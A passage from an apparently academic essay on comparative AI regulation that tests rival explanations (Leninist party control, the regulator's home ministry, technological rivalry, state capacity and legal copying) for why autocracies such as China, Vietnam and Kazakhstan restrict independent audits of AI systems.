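This comparison makes democracies look somewhat better than they are. The United States and Britain have far more AI evaluators than most countries, and most of the leading AI companies are American. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have no equivalent of METR, but most democracies don't have one either.

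### Other explanations

Five other explanations could account for at least part of the pattern. For each one, the table gives an observation that would favour it and a different result that would favour the coordination-goods account.

| Rival explanation | Observation in its favour | Result that would favour the coordination-goods account |
|---|---|---|
| Leninist parties control all information | Autocracies without such a party let outsiders audit police and welfare systems | They block those audits as firmly as China does |
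| The regulator's home ministry shapes the rules | Outsiders gain freedom when a science ministry replaces a censor | The rules for companies change, but outsiders stay just as restricted |
| Technological rivalry makes governments secretive | Governments hide findings that help foreign competitors and leave domestic scandals alone | They also hide scandals of no use to competitors |
| The state lacks capacity | Audits of state systems appear as more testers finish their training | There are more testers, but still no such audits |
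| Governments copy foreign laws | They copy protections for outsiders along with everything else | They drop those protections and keep the state's powers |

A Leninist party controls the press, the courts and every sizeable association, and might restrict independent AI research out of habit, even when the research is politically harmless. This would help explain why Chinese chatbots refuse requests for criticism that involve no organising. But the Emirates and Kazakhstan punish false news without a Leninist party. The Chinese evidence is also mixed, because censors concentrated on posts about collective action and Concordia AI has been free to publish unfavourable tests. Leninism may explain how thorough China's controls are, but autocracies do not seem to need it to have such controls.

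The evidence better supports explaining the pattern by which ministry houses the regulator than by regime type. China and Vietnam have the same kind of ruling party, yet their AI rules look quite different. China's lead agency is the CAC, which already dealt mainly with online content, and its filing standard begins with subversion. Vietnam gave the lead to its science ministry and got a law that resembles product regulation. In September 2026, that ministry responded to global calls to slow AI development by saying Vietnam would keep using AI while improving its governance, as one might expect from a ministry whose job is to promote technology (Viet Nam News, *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development*, 2026).

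This explanation accounts better for what companies must test than for what critics may say. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, which the police ministry enforced, already required internet platforms to remove material hostile to the state, so the AI law had less need to cover it. Rulers also choose which ministry leads. An autocrat who worried mainly about how chatbots affect public opinion would naturally give the job to a censor, and the choice of ministry would then reflect his fears rather than be a separate cause.

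Rivalry between countries is a good explanation for the security language in London and Washington, the American export controls, and China's rules on software flaws. It should matter most for findings about weapons, hacking and the abilities of leading models. It does not explain well why a government would hide the error rate of a city's police cameras, unless officials feared that foreigners would exploit the errors. Chinese evaluators have published most freely on some subjects that interest a foreign rival, including hacking and biology, but have not examined the state's own systems. This counts against the rivalry explanation, although rivalry may still explain the advice to Chinese researchers not to travel to the United States.

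Copying from the EU's act explains much of Vietnam's law, but not what Vietnam left out or added. A drafter could have dropped the whistleblower article for an ordinary reason, such as a plan to cover the subject in another law, so its absence is suggestive at most. Comparing every country that has borrowed from the act would provide much better evidence, particularly if autocracies and democracies tended to leave out different parts.

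Limited state capacity is the hardest of the five explanations to rule out in Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Vietnam's law depends on inspectors, accredited auditors and officials who know how to assess an AI system, all of whom may be scarce for years. Limited capacity is easier to rule out in China, because China clearly has capable testers and the gap in their published work follows political lines.

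Vietnam's requirement to publish impact assessments makes it unusually easy to distinguish incapacity from suppression. Testing a model takes skill and computing power, but any reporter can read a published assessment and ask why a hospital ignored its warnings. If agencies publish nothing because nobody knows how to write an assessment, a lack of capacity is the more likely explanation. Suppression is more likely if agencies publish competent assessments and officials then punish reporters for discussing them.
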